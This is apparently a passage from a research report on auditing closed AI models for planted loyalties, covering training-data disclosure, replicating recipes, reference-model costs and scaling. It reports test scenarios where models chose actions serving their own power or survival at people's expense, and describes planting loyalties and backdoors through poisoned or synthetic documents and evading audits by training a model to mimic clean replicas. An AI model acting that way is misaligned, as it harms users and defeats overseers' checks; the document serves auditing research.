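Outsiders learn about a closed developer's recipe mainly from the system card, which is the developer's own report on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and from the public summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires.

The table covers two models from September 2026. The OpenAI column combines the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Anthropic column covers the introduction to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

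| Part of the recipe | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Over 10 trillion text tokens; names Common Crawl and describes other sources in general terms; no proportions | A "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data; no proportions |
| Filtering | Aims and general methods, such as keyword rules and classifiers | Deduplication and classification |
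| Order of the data | Nothing | Nothing beyond pretraining first, post-training second |
| Architecture | Kinds of input and output | Kind of output |
| Optimiser settings, such as the learning rate | Nothing | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models | From unnamed "other models" |
| Reward signals | Reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason; no list of what earns a reward | Paid workers choose between answers; no further detail |
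| Safety training | Aims and some methods, such as practice against an automated attacker | Aims, in a published constitution |

An outsider can learn little even from the figures in the table. "More than 10 trillion" is the top bracket on the EU form, so GPT-6 Astra could have trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. When asked on the same form for the most relevant web domains, OpenAI answered with kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals".

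Some of this vagueness is deliberate policy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the form requires different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets. But many developers disclose less than the form requests. Five days after enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the summaries, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not identified the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

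AIAL has since found 80 summaries and believes another 46 are missing. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1's a C and a D+. The original Apertus's summary got an A and an A+. The grades mostly reflect the needs of copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. An auditor who wants to rebuild the mixture needs more, including the proportions.

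Developers are no more open about the models themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall overstates how much developers changed, because the 2025 index also applied stricter criteria to several questions and scored some secretive companies for the first time.

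### What the gaps would do to a loyalty audit

OpenAI's summary has enough detail to show why an outside replica could mislead. An auditor who suspects GPT-6 Astra of favouring OpenAI might, for example, train a replica on public text to find out how much favouritism is normal.

OpenAI trained Astra partly on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The auditor can't obtain these conversations, which probably mention OpenAI and its products more often than ordinary web pages do. Earlier GPT models, which presumably learned to describe themselves as OpenAI's products, also wrote some of the training text. Astra's answers might therefore be warmer toward OpenAI than the replica's, even if nobody planted anything.

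The auditor could ask an earlier GPT model, such as GPT-5.5, to write similar synthetic text. But if someone had planted a loyalty in GPT-5.5, both Astra and the replica could inherit it, and comparing them would not reveal it. OpenAI states that Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, which rules out inheritance through the weights but not through synthetic training text.

Some of Astra's training data is as recent as August 2026, so a replica trained on older public text could miss a recent change in a politician's reputation.

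An auditor doesn't need to reproduce every part of the recipe equally well. For a favouritism score, the most important parts are probably the amount and tone of text about the principal and comparable people, the models that wrote the synthetic data, and the developer's rules for answering questions about public figures. Training settings matter more when the auditor compares weights. In Khilar's work, a changed learning rate caused false alarms.

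### Copying a recipe from its description

Researchers have tried to copy undisclosed recipes since 2019, usually to make a capable model public rather than to audit one. OpenAI had described WebText, the training set for its GPT-2 model, without releasing it. WebText consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen applied the same rule to build OpenWebText, a set of about eight million documents, roughly as many as OpenAI had. They had to choose their own methods for extracting text and removing duplicates, and some pages had changed or vanished. They then trained a model of GPT-2's full size on OpenWebText, and it predicted ordinary text about as well as the original.

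Meta disclosed far more about the first LLaMA in 2023, including its architecture, its main training settings and the share of data from each of seven sources. The company Together and its partners used this description to build RedPajama, a public dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. They still had to guess which Common Crawl snapshots to use and how Meta's quality filter worked. They set the filter's threshold to leave about as much text as Meta had reported.

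Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu then trained OpenLLaMA on RedPajama with Meta's published settings, and it performed about as well as LLaMA on most of their tests. Despite the matching settings, it was weak at writing code because their tokenizer merged consecutive spaces, which carry meaning in languages such as Python.

Post-training is easier to imitate when the developer has published the base model. Meta released the base of Llama 3.1 but not the data that turned it into an assistant. In November 2024 Ai2 released Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with public data and code, and applied it to the same base. The resulting 8B assistant scored slightly higher than Meta's on average, but about 85 to Meta's 75 on safety tests. Ai2 wanted a good assistant rather than a copy of Meta's, but the results show that two assistants can share a base and have similar overall scores while differing noticeably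 in what they refuse.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, prompted another round of copying. DeepSeek published the weights and described the training, but kept the data and training code private. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the reward-based part of the training on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model DeepSeek had also used. Their first attempt scored 30 on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47. They suspected that the published description left out important details. With several changes of their own, which they published as DAPO, they reached 50.

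DAPO matched DeepSeek's score, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it used the same method. For an auditor, this is the main weakness of all these projects. They measured success by ability, but The MultiBERTs showed that even models trained with the same recipe and almost equal in accuracy can have very different biases.

Other R1 projects trained on R1's own outputs, a shortcut that an auditor should avoid. Hugging Face's Open-R1 trained a 7B model on about 350,000 worked solutions written by R1, and the result roughly matched a 7B model that DeepSeek had made in a similar way. A replica trained on the audited model's answers may resemble that model closely, but it can also learn any loyalty the model has.

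### A peculiarity that nobody planted

A fully open model has helped to expose something odd in another developer's model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

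| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The fully open Olmo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and its results with spurious ones were mostly flat. A researcher who had tested only Qwen could have concluded that spurious rewards teach mathematics.

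Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing a Python program while working out an answer, although it had no way to run the program. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards made it do this about 90% of the time or more, up from 65%.

They also proposed an explanation for how random rewards could strengthen a habit, which Shao and colleagues developed further in the 2026 revision. The training method limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.05 is capped at 0.06. Once it reaches that cap, rewards stop counting but penalties still do. A token with probability 0.9 would have a cap of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so its rewards always count. Over many random rewards and penalties, this favours whatever the model already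 does most often. For Qwen, that was writing code, which happened to help.

Other researchers dispute this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternatives. The first is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On that account, the spurious rewards helped it retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards based on anything other than the correct answer changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The second alternative is that stronger models in general benefit from random rewards, and that the bias from the cap is too small to matter.

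Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama, but found that the usual chat format sharply reduced the untrained Qwen's accuracy. Some of the apparent learning may have been the model adapting to the format.

Nobody outside Alibaba can settle the matter by searching Qwen's training data, but researchers can do more with Olmo because its data and checkpoints are public. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both received the same sample answers and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the strength of the sample answers can't be the whole explanation. Something in those 5 billion tokens, or in the new settings that came with them,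 changed how the model responds to later training.

None of this suggests that Alibaba intended the effect. An auditor who saw only that the same procedure improved one model by 21 points and another hardly at all might suspect a hidden mechanism, though the cause was probably an ordinary choice of pretraining text. The same post-training can have very different effects on two clean bases, so an auditor who gives an open base model the suspect's post-training cannot assume that any remaining difference comes from tampering.

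### One change to the training data

The cleanest way to learn the effect of a mismatch is to train two models from scratch and change only one part of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For another, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats and replaced them with other text to keep the amount of training data the same.

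The stronger version of the filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The filtered model did no better than chance on dangerous biology when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Its general abilities did not appear to suffer. Further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject did not fully restore the knowledge, although the model could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

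Removing a subject from the pretraining data changed the model mainly on that subject, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a matched control. However, the filter in the experiment erred on the side of removing harmless text, so the two models differ in more than their exposure to dangerous material. Closed recipes are also hard to guess. Several leading developers say they filter pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how, or how much.

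Knowledge is easier to remove from a model than an attitude is. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is one, which is closer to a loyalty than to knowledge. They reused O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered pretrained model and trained three others of the same size. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data for one. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

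They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's power or survival at people's expense. The first column of results covers scenarios that the synthetic documents also dealt with, and the second covers scenarios that the documents did not.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
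| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of favourable text lowered the rate by 36 percentage points. If text about a company worked the same way, two developers' models could have very different favouritism scores because one developer had included more of that company's publicity. No public summary is detailed enough to reveal a 1% difference in the data.

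The six-point increase in the third row is less certain. Tice and colleagues' error bars account for changes in question wording but not in the training seed, and the effect disappeared on new scenarios. They also wrote thousands of documents for each covered scenario, so the 1% was much more concentrated on the test than incidental publicity would be.

All four models then received identical post-training, based on Ai2's published data for Olmo 3. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%. An auditor who copied a closed model's post-training perfectly could therefore still end up with a model whose rate of bad choices differed by 25 points because of pretraining.

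After post-training, the model pretrained on examples of badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more examples of a behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. A replica builder therefore can't assume that a known difference in pretraining will move the finished assistant's score in the same direction.

They also found that adding the favourable documents only in the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit. If later text has more influence per token, an auditor has reason to work on mid-training first and match it most closely. The auditor can vary this stage by starting from a published checkpoint instead of training from scratch.

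### Starting from the suspect's own base

If the developer has published the suspect's base model, the auditor can redo only the post-training, with data such as Tülu 3's or Olmo 3's. The new assistant then shares the suspect's pretraining text, architecture and tokenizer, along with any innocent preferences the base model acquired from them. Any remaining difference must come from post-training or from chance in the new training.

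This works well for a loyalty that entered during post-training, but if the loyalty was already in the base, the auditor's assistant would inherit it. The auditor also has to trust that the published base is the one the product was built on. With the product's weights, the auditor can use Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test to check that the two are related, but the test can't show whether the developer altered the base before publishing it. And because the auditor's post-training will differ from the developer's, the two assistants will differ in many ordinary ways, as Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 did in their safety scores.

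An outside reference, such as Olmo or Apertus, makes up for the weakness of this approach. If the suspect favours the principal far more than the re-trained assistant does, the likely cause is post-training. If both favour the principal much more than the outside reference does, the cause is probably in the base model, though the auditor would still have to rule out innocent pretraining text.

### Retraining inside the developer's facilities

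Only the developer can supply the full recipe, and it could let an auditor use the recipe without taking a copy away. No leading developer is known to have allowed this, but the methods for checking a training run suggest how it would work:

1. The developer gives the auditor hashes of all the data, code and checkpoints before learning which parts the auditor will examine.
2. The auditor picks segments of the original run, reruns them on the developer's machines and checks that they lead to the recorded checkpoints.
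3. The auditor searches the data for suspected principals and removes or replaces doubtful documents.
4. The auditor resumes training from a checkpoint that predates those documents, with everything else unchanged.
5. The auditor puts the same questions to the new model and the product, and takes away only the scores.

Steps 1 and 2 establish whether the developer has shown the real data. Steps 3 and 4 then produce something close to a matched control.

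The auditor still has to trust several things. Unless the developer's software is deterministic, the rerun in step 2 has to tolerate some difference from the original, and the effect of a few hundred extra documents could fall within that tolerance. The developer owns the machines and the software, so a senior insider could tamper with the rerun as well as the original. Replaying a few steps on a computer that the auditor brings into the building would make tampering harder, and the confidential data could stay in the building.

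Step 3 is the weakest because the auditor may fail to recognise the planted documents. If that happens, the new model will learn from them too, and the comparison will show no difference. The risk is greatest with synthetic text from a compromised earlier model, which can pass on that model's traits through subliminal learning.

An auditor can reduce that risk by replacing whole sources instead of individual documents, for example by substituting public datasets for all the private post-training data and all text by the developer's own models. This removes planted material that nobody has recognised, but also the innocent influences the auditor wanted to match, so *a* − *b* grows again. Training one replica each way would help. If the loyalty disappears only when the auditor replaces a whole source, that source is worth searching more closely.

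A developer that refuses to allow retraining could still tell the auditor how many documents mention the principal and each of several comparable people, from which sources, at which stage of training and in what tone. The auditor could then build a replica from public text mixed in the same proportions, which would remove some of the innocent difference without revealing much of the recipe. The auditor would have to rely on the developer's figures, and a culprit with enough authority could leave the planted documents out of the count. The planted part would still show up in the comparison, however, because the replica would contain only the declared amount of favourable text. Overstating the amount of innocent praise would be more dangerous, because the auditor would then build the favouritism into the replica. Checking a random sample of the counted documents against the hashes from step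 1 would make that lie harder to sustain.

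## What does a reference cost, and what can a small one say about a large suspect?

An auditor who decides to train a replica can estimate the cost in advance. Training a language model takes about

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more.

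The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its data mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens. A replica of that size would need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100, a common NVIDIA processor, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run job, so the training would take about 790,000 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $1.6 million. Nineteen replicas, the fewest that allow a rank test at the 0.05 level, would cost about $30 million.

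Real runs take somewhat longer. Ettinger and colleagues report that each H100 processed 1,960 tokens a second while training the 32B model. At that speed, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the main run would have taken about 780,000 hours. Crashes and slow periods brought the total to about 977,000, so an auditor should probably add a quarter to the formula's estimate.

Slower hardware can add far more. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a smaller model, gives a total of 5.7 × 10²² operations and about 250,000 processor-hours. The same work would have taken about 40,000 processor-hours at Ai2's speed. EngGPT2's developers trained mainly on the A100, an older NVIDIA processor, and ran it at about a fifth of its top speed, while Ai2 ran its H100s at about two-fifths of theirs.

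Some large models take less compute to train than their size suggests. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and *N* counts only those. K2 Horizon's flagship has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion per token. Its pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than twice as many as the Olmo-sized replica. Outsiders usually don't know these figures for a closed model.

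### What developers have reported

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million. They assume a price of $2 an hour for each of the 1,024 H100s in the cluster, over the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took about 9.

*Pythia* (2023) reports that training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) lists A100 rental prices of $1.39 to $1.79 an hour in November 2025. At those prices, the whole suite would cost less than a single Olmo 3 model.

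*Apertus* (2025) estimates that pretraining the original 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the formula gives. The main run used about 6 million processor-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The Swiss team thinks repeating the run with everything already set up would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 processors, or 8.8 million processor-hours including overheads.

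| Model | What the figure covers | Processor-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | One model of each size, up to 12B | 136,070 | $190,000–240,000 at 2025 rents |
| EngGPT2 | All stages | About 250,000 | €500,000, as reported |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | All stages, on a dedicated cluster | About 1.4 million | $2.75 million, as reported |
| Apertus 70B | Pretraining | 6–8.8 million | $12–18 million at $2 an hour |

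The last price is hypothetical, because the Swiss supercomputing centre trained Apertus on its own machine.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 400 times as many as the Olmo-sized replica. At the same price per operation, one replica of Grok 4 would cost about $700 million and nineteen would cost about $13 billion. Newer frontier models have probably taken even more computing to train. No auditor will train even one full-size replica of such a model, so an outside reference for a frontier suspect will nearly always be smaller than the suspect.

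### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers one successful run by people who already know what to do. Developers usually need several attempts before a run succeeds. Pythia's developers trained two versions of each model and then retrained the whole suite, using 544,280 hours in total, four times the figure in the table.

Experiments before the final run add to the cost. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), a study of a family of Arabic models, found that testing tokenizers, data mixtures and settings used about a quarter as much electricity as training the four final models. The Noor team expects this share of the work to grow roughly in line with model size, because faults in a large model cost more to track down. Ai2 kept its experiments cheap by developing the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The $2.75 million figure excludes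 those experiments.

An auditor who reuses a published recipe can skip most of this, but one who is guessing at a closed developer's recipe may need a trial run for every uncertain setting.

Staff and data work are harder to price. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists more than 100 people who worked on that release, though many of them collected data or added image and audio abilities that a replica for an audit wouldn't need. Four engineers working on replicas for a year, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost $1.2 million. That is nearly as much as the computing for one 32B replica, but only 4% of the computing for nineteen.

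Testing usually takes little compute, but not if the behaviour is very rare. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* describes putting 128 maths problems to Pythia models of nine sizes, at eight checkpoints each, with at least 32,000 answers per problem. This took at least 81,000 A100-hours, well over half as many as Pythia's developers had needed to train one model of each size. An auditor would need about as many answers, roughly 30,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers.

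### Cheaper references

An auditor can use published models without paying to train them, but there are too few independent ones for a strict statistical test. The auditor may therefore want to add some of their own without paying for nineteen complete runs. These prices cover only computing, at $2 an hour. All but the last row come from the formula and exclude the extra 25% for crashes.

| What the auditor trains | One model | Nineteen models |
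|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining, 32B | $1.6 million | $30 million |
| All of pretraining, 7B | $340,000 | $6.5 million |
| The last tenth of pretraining, 32B | $160,000 | $3 million |
| Mid-training only, 32B | $27,000 | $510,000 |
| Imitation stage of post-training only, 32B | $18,000 | $350,000 |

The third and fourth rows are for an auditor who branches from an intermediate checkpoint. Xu and colleagues did this on a large scale when they made Apertus 1.5 from the original models. They logged about 2 million processor-hours, a third of what the main run of the original 70B took.

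Olmicro is especially convenient for branching new training runs from existing checkpoints. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each training stage and began the next with a fresh optimizer. An auditor can therefore start a new mid-training run from any pretraining checkpoint the way Ai2 did. Olmo 3's stages, by contrast, form one continuous run in which the optimizer's state carries over.

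Nineteen branches share everything that happened before they split, including any preference the model picked up by chance, so they will probably resemble one another more than nineteen separately trained models would. An auditor who used them as the null distribution would then underestimate how much clean models vary, and might accuse a clean suspect.

A compromise is to train a few models from scratch and branch from each. With a 7B model, three full pretraining runs would cost about $1 million, and nineteen mid-training branches divided among them would add only $110,000. Three runs are a small sample, but unlike a single run, they would let the auditor check whether scores differ more between runs than between branches of the same run. If they do, the extra branches are no substitute for more full runs.

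Repeating only post-training is cheaper still, though the price depends on which part the auditor repeats. To choose a setting for the imitation stage, Ai2 trained four versions of the 32B model, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. An auditor who copied Ai2's setting would need to train only one version, hence the $18,000. Reward-based training can cost much more. Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 extra days of it on 224 processors, which comes to about $230,000. EngGPT2's entire post-training took about 4,000 processor-hours.

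Models that differ only in their post-training share even more than branches do, including every preference of the base model.

### Sharing the bill

Several auditors could share one set of replicas, because knowing how much clean models vary is useful for auditing more than one suspect. If the auditors of six companies shared nineteen 32B replicas, each would pay about $5 million. A matched control or an activation-matched copy is useful for only one suspect, because the auditor builds it for that particular model.

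Auditors sharing a set of nineteen replicas would do better to divide the money among several training recipes than to use one recipe for them all. They would also have to keep their questions private, because a culprit who knew them could train the suspect to answer as the replicas do. The replicas would eventually go out of date. Repeating the 100-billion-token mid-training with recent text would cost about $510,000 for the whole set, and it might not teach the models everything that had changed.

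Public institutes could afford to train nineteen 32B replicas. That takes a little over three times as many operations as pretraining Apertus 70B, which Swiss public institutions have already paid for. University groups can train small models on their own equipment. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates that a machine with four H100s, then priced at about $130,000, could retrain the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in eight or nine days. If the machine's price is spread over five years of use, the hardware cost is about $600 per run. Nineteen runs would take five or six months, at a hardware cost of about $11,000.

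The developers could also pay for reference models. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. A joint fund would be a tiny expense for companies of this size. A university or public institute should run the fund, because if a developer could influence a reference model's data, that model would have the same weakness as the developer's own checkpoint.

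### How far behind are the fully open models?

Even a free reference may be much less capable than the suspect, though the gap depends on the test. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B. Olmo scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3).

Xu and colleagues report that the 8B Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, but that fully open models in general still trail open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. Fully open models are therefore probably more than three months behind the closed ones.

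Developers don't publish the sizes of most frontier models, but training compute gives some idea of the gap between them and fully open models. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 74 times the figure for Apertus 70B, one of the most expensive fully open models to train. The gap may narrow. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announces Ai2's release of training software for mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters and calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. The software would make a much larger Olmo possible, but Ai2 would still have to pay for the training.

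The capability gap between a small reference model and a large suspect hardly matters for some tests. For example, a model doesn't have to be good at physics to describe one politician more kindly than another. The gap matters much more if the suspect works as an agent. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering, the search was the revealing behaviour. A reference model that can't use a search tool reliably can't show what a clean model would have looked up.

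### What small models don't know

A small model may not have learned who the principal is. Ettinger and colleagues' tables show how much factual knowledge depends on size. In the first test below, the models had to answer from memory questions that people had typed into Google. In the second, each question came with a passage containing the answer. Scores are percentages, with the smaller model first in each cell.

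| Family | From memory | From a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | 32.6, 49.0 | 93.5, 94.5 |
| Marin (8B and 32B) | 42.6, 55.1 | 93.4, 94.4 |
| Apertus (8B and 70B) | 35.0, 43.1 | 89.6, 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 36.7, 53.1 | 89.2, 92.9 |

The larger models remember far more, but the smaller ones are nearly as good at using facts in front of them.

If a small reference has learned little about a company's chief executive, it will treat that person like anybody else and score close to 0 for favouritism, which can look like fairness. A large clean model has been trained on thousands of articles about the same person and may have absorbed a favourable view from them. An auditor who compared a large suspect with the small reference would then count this difference in knowledge as evidence against the suspect.

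The second column suggests a partial remedy, which is to put the same short, neutral biography of each person in the question. This would give the small model the basic facts, but not the attitudes that a larger model picks up from years of press coverage. The auditor can also choose comparison names that appear about as often as the principal's in the reference's training data. Anyone can count these appearances if the model is fully open. The small model's lack of knowledge should then affect all the scores about equally, so subtracting one score from another would remove most of the effect.

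### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Some evidence suggests that models of different sizes learn in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering three architectures and two training datasets. At each point in training, it compared the probability a model gave to a word with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

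Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The models also went through the same phases. Early in training, their predictions mostly reflected how common each word was. Later they followed pairs of words, then longer and longer sequences. Larger models went through these phases in the same order but moved further away from the simplest patterns.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. After the first 80 steps, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher. This is encouraging for an auditor who cannot copy a suspect's architecture, though these models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and trained for 4,000 steps.

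The study is much less informative about favouritism. A preference for one person could easily fit in the 2% that the three predictors leave unexplained. Michaelov and colleagues also chose test sentences in which only the first word had a capital letter. This excludes almost every sentence that names a person or company, so the models may still disagree about Elon Musk even if they agree about ordinary words.

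Lamerton and Roger provide more direct evidence. They planted a loyalty to a politician in 1.5B, 7B and 32B models, and it appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of suitable conversations respectively. It was equally narrow at all three sizes, appearing in at most 2.5% of unsuitable conversations. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10%, 17% and 10% of 30 attempts per model, too few attempts to show a trend. Together with the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes, these results suggest that experiments on small models are a fair guide to whether an attack will work on somewhat larger ones.

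Even if an attack carries over from a small model to a large one, a clean model's score may not. Lamerton and Roger single out the untouched 1.5B model as a notable case among the untouched models because it often looked loyal in the fully informed audit. A clean model's score can evidently depend on its size, so the difference between a large suspect's score and a small reference's can reflect size as well as loyalty. All three sizes tested also came from one family, Qwen 2.5, and the largest is small by commercial standards.

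The comparison methods have had even less testing at scale. The main tests of activation matching used suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder comparisons had about 20 billion. Larger models have more activations and probably more features, so a narrow loyalty might be a smaller part of what a crosscoder has to describe. But the loyalty might be easier to find if larger models represent the principal more clearly. Without an experiment on a large model with a planted loyalty, an auditor can't tell which effect is stronger.

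### Estimating a clean score at a larger size

If clean scores change steadily with size, an auditor can measure the trend on small models and extend it to larger ones. This requires a ladder, a series of models of different sizes trained with one recipe. Olmicro is the clearest example. Ai2 fitted a straight line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models against the logarithm of their size, and used it to predict the score of the 2.7B model. Ai2 reports that the prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score, 56.5.

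The same procedure could work for favouritism:

1. Give every model on the ladder the same post-training, because Ai2 released only base models.
2. Put the audit questions to all of them.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their size.
4. Read off the score that the line predicts for a clean model of the suspect's size.
5. Compare the suspect with that prediction, allowing for the uncertainty.

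Suppose that clean models of Olmicro's five sizes score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.20 on average. A line fitted to these scores rises by about 0.10 for every tenfold increase in size, so it predicts 0.31 for a model with 32 billion parameters. If a 32B suspect scores 0.50, it exceeds the largest clean model's score by 0.30, but the predicted score by only 0.19. From the trend alone, the auditor would expect more than a third of the apparent favouritism.

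The uncertainty grows with the distance from the models that the auditor has measured. For a straight-line fit to *n* models, the 95% margin around the prediction is

*t* × *s* × √[1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² ÷ Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²],

where *s* is the typical distance of a model's score from the line, *x* is the logarithm of the suspect's size, *x*ᵢ is the same for each model on the ladder, and *x̄* is their average. The multiplier *t* is 3.2 with only five models and falls towards 2 as the number increases. If *s* is 0.03, the margins are as follows. The prices come from the formula again and leave out post-training.

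| Copies of the ladder | Price | Margin at 32 billion parameters | Margin at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $170,000 | ±0.22 | ±0.39 |
| 5 | $840,000 | ±0.08 | ±0.13 |
| 19 | $3.2 million | ±0.07 | ±0.08 |

With one copy of each size, the suspect's 0.50 is within the margin, so the auditor cannot call it unusual. With five copies, a clean 32B model should score between 0.23 and 0.39, so 0.50 is suspicious. Five copies of each small model cost about half as much as one 32B replica, so they are worth buying if the scores do follow a straight line.

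A line fitted to small models' scores may predict too low a score for a large clean model if the preference depends on an ability or a fact that the small models lack. Their scores would then stay flat and rise suddenly at some larger size. Ettinger and colleagues met the same problem with mathematics and code benchmarks, where small models often do no better than chance. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which rises gradually before the model starts getting answers right. An auditor could likewise measure how much more probability a model gives to a favourable sentence about the principal than to an unfavourable one, instead of waiting for it to write something favourable.

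A favouritism score also cannot exceed 1, so a rising line must eventually flatten. The ladder corrects only for size, so it doesn't remove innocent differences between the recipes, such as the suspect's developer having collected more text about the principal or used different post-training.

According to PyTorchKR, Ai2 pretrained each Olmicro model on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. The larger models were therefore trained on more text as well as having more parameters, and the line cannot separate the two effects. It applies best to a suspect with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but large models rarely have one that high. A 32B model would need about 64 trillion tokens at that ratio, and Ai2's supply of about 6 trillion limits the ladder to roughly 3 billion parameters.

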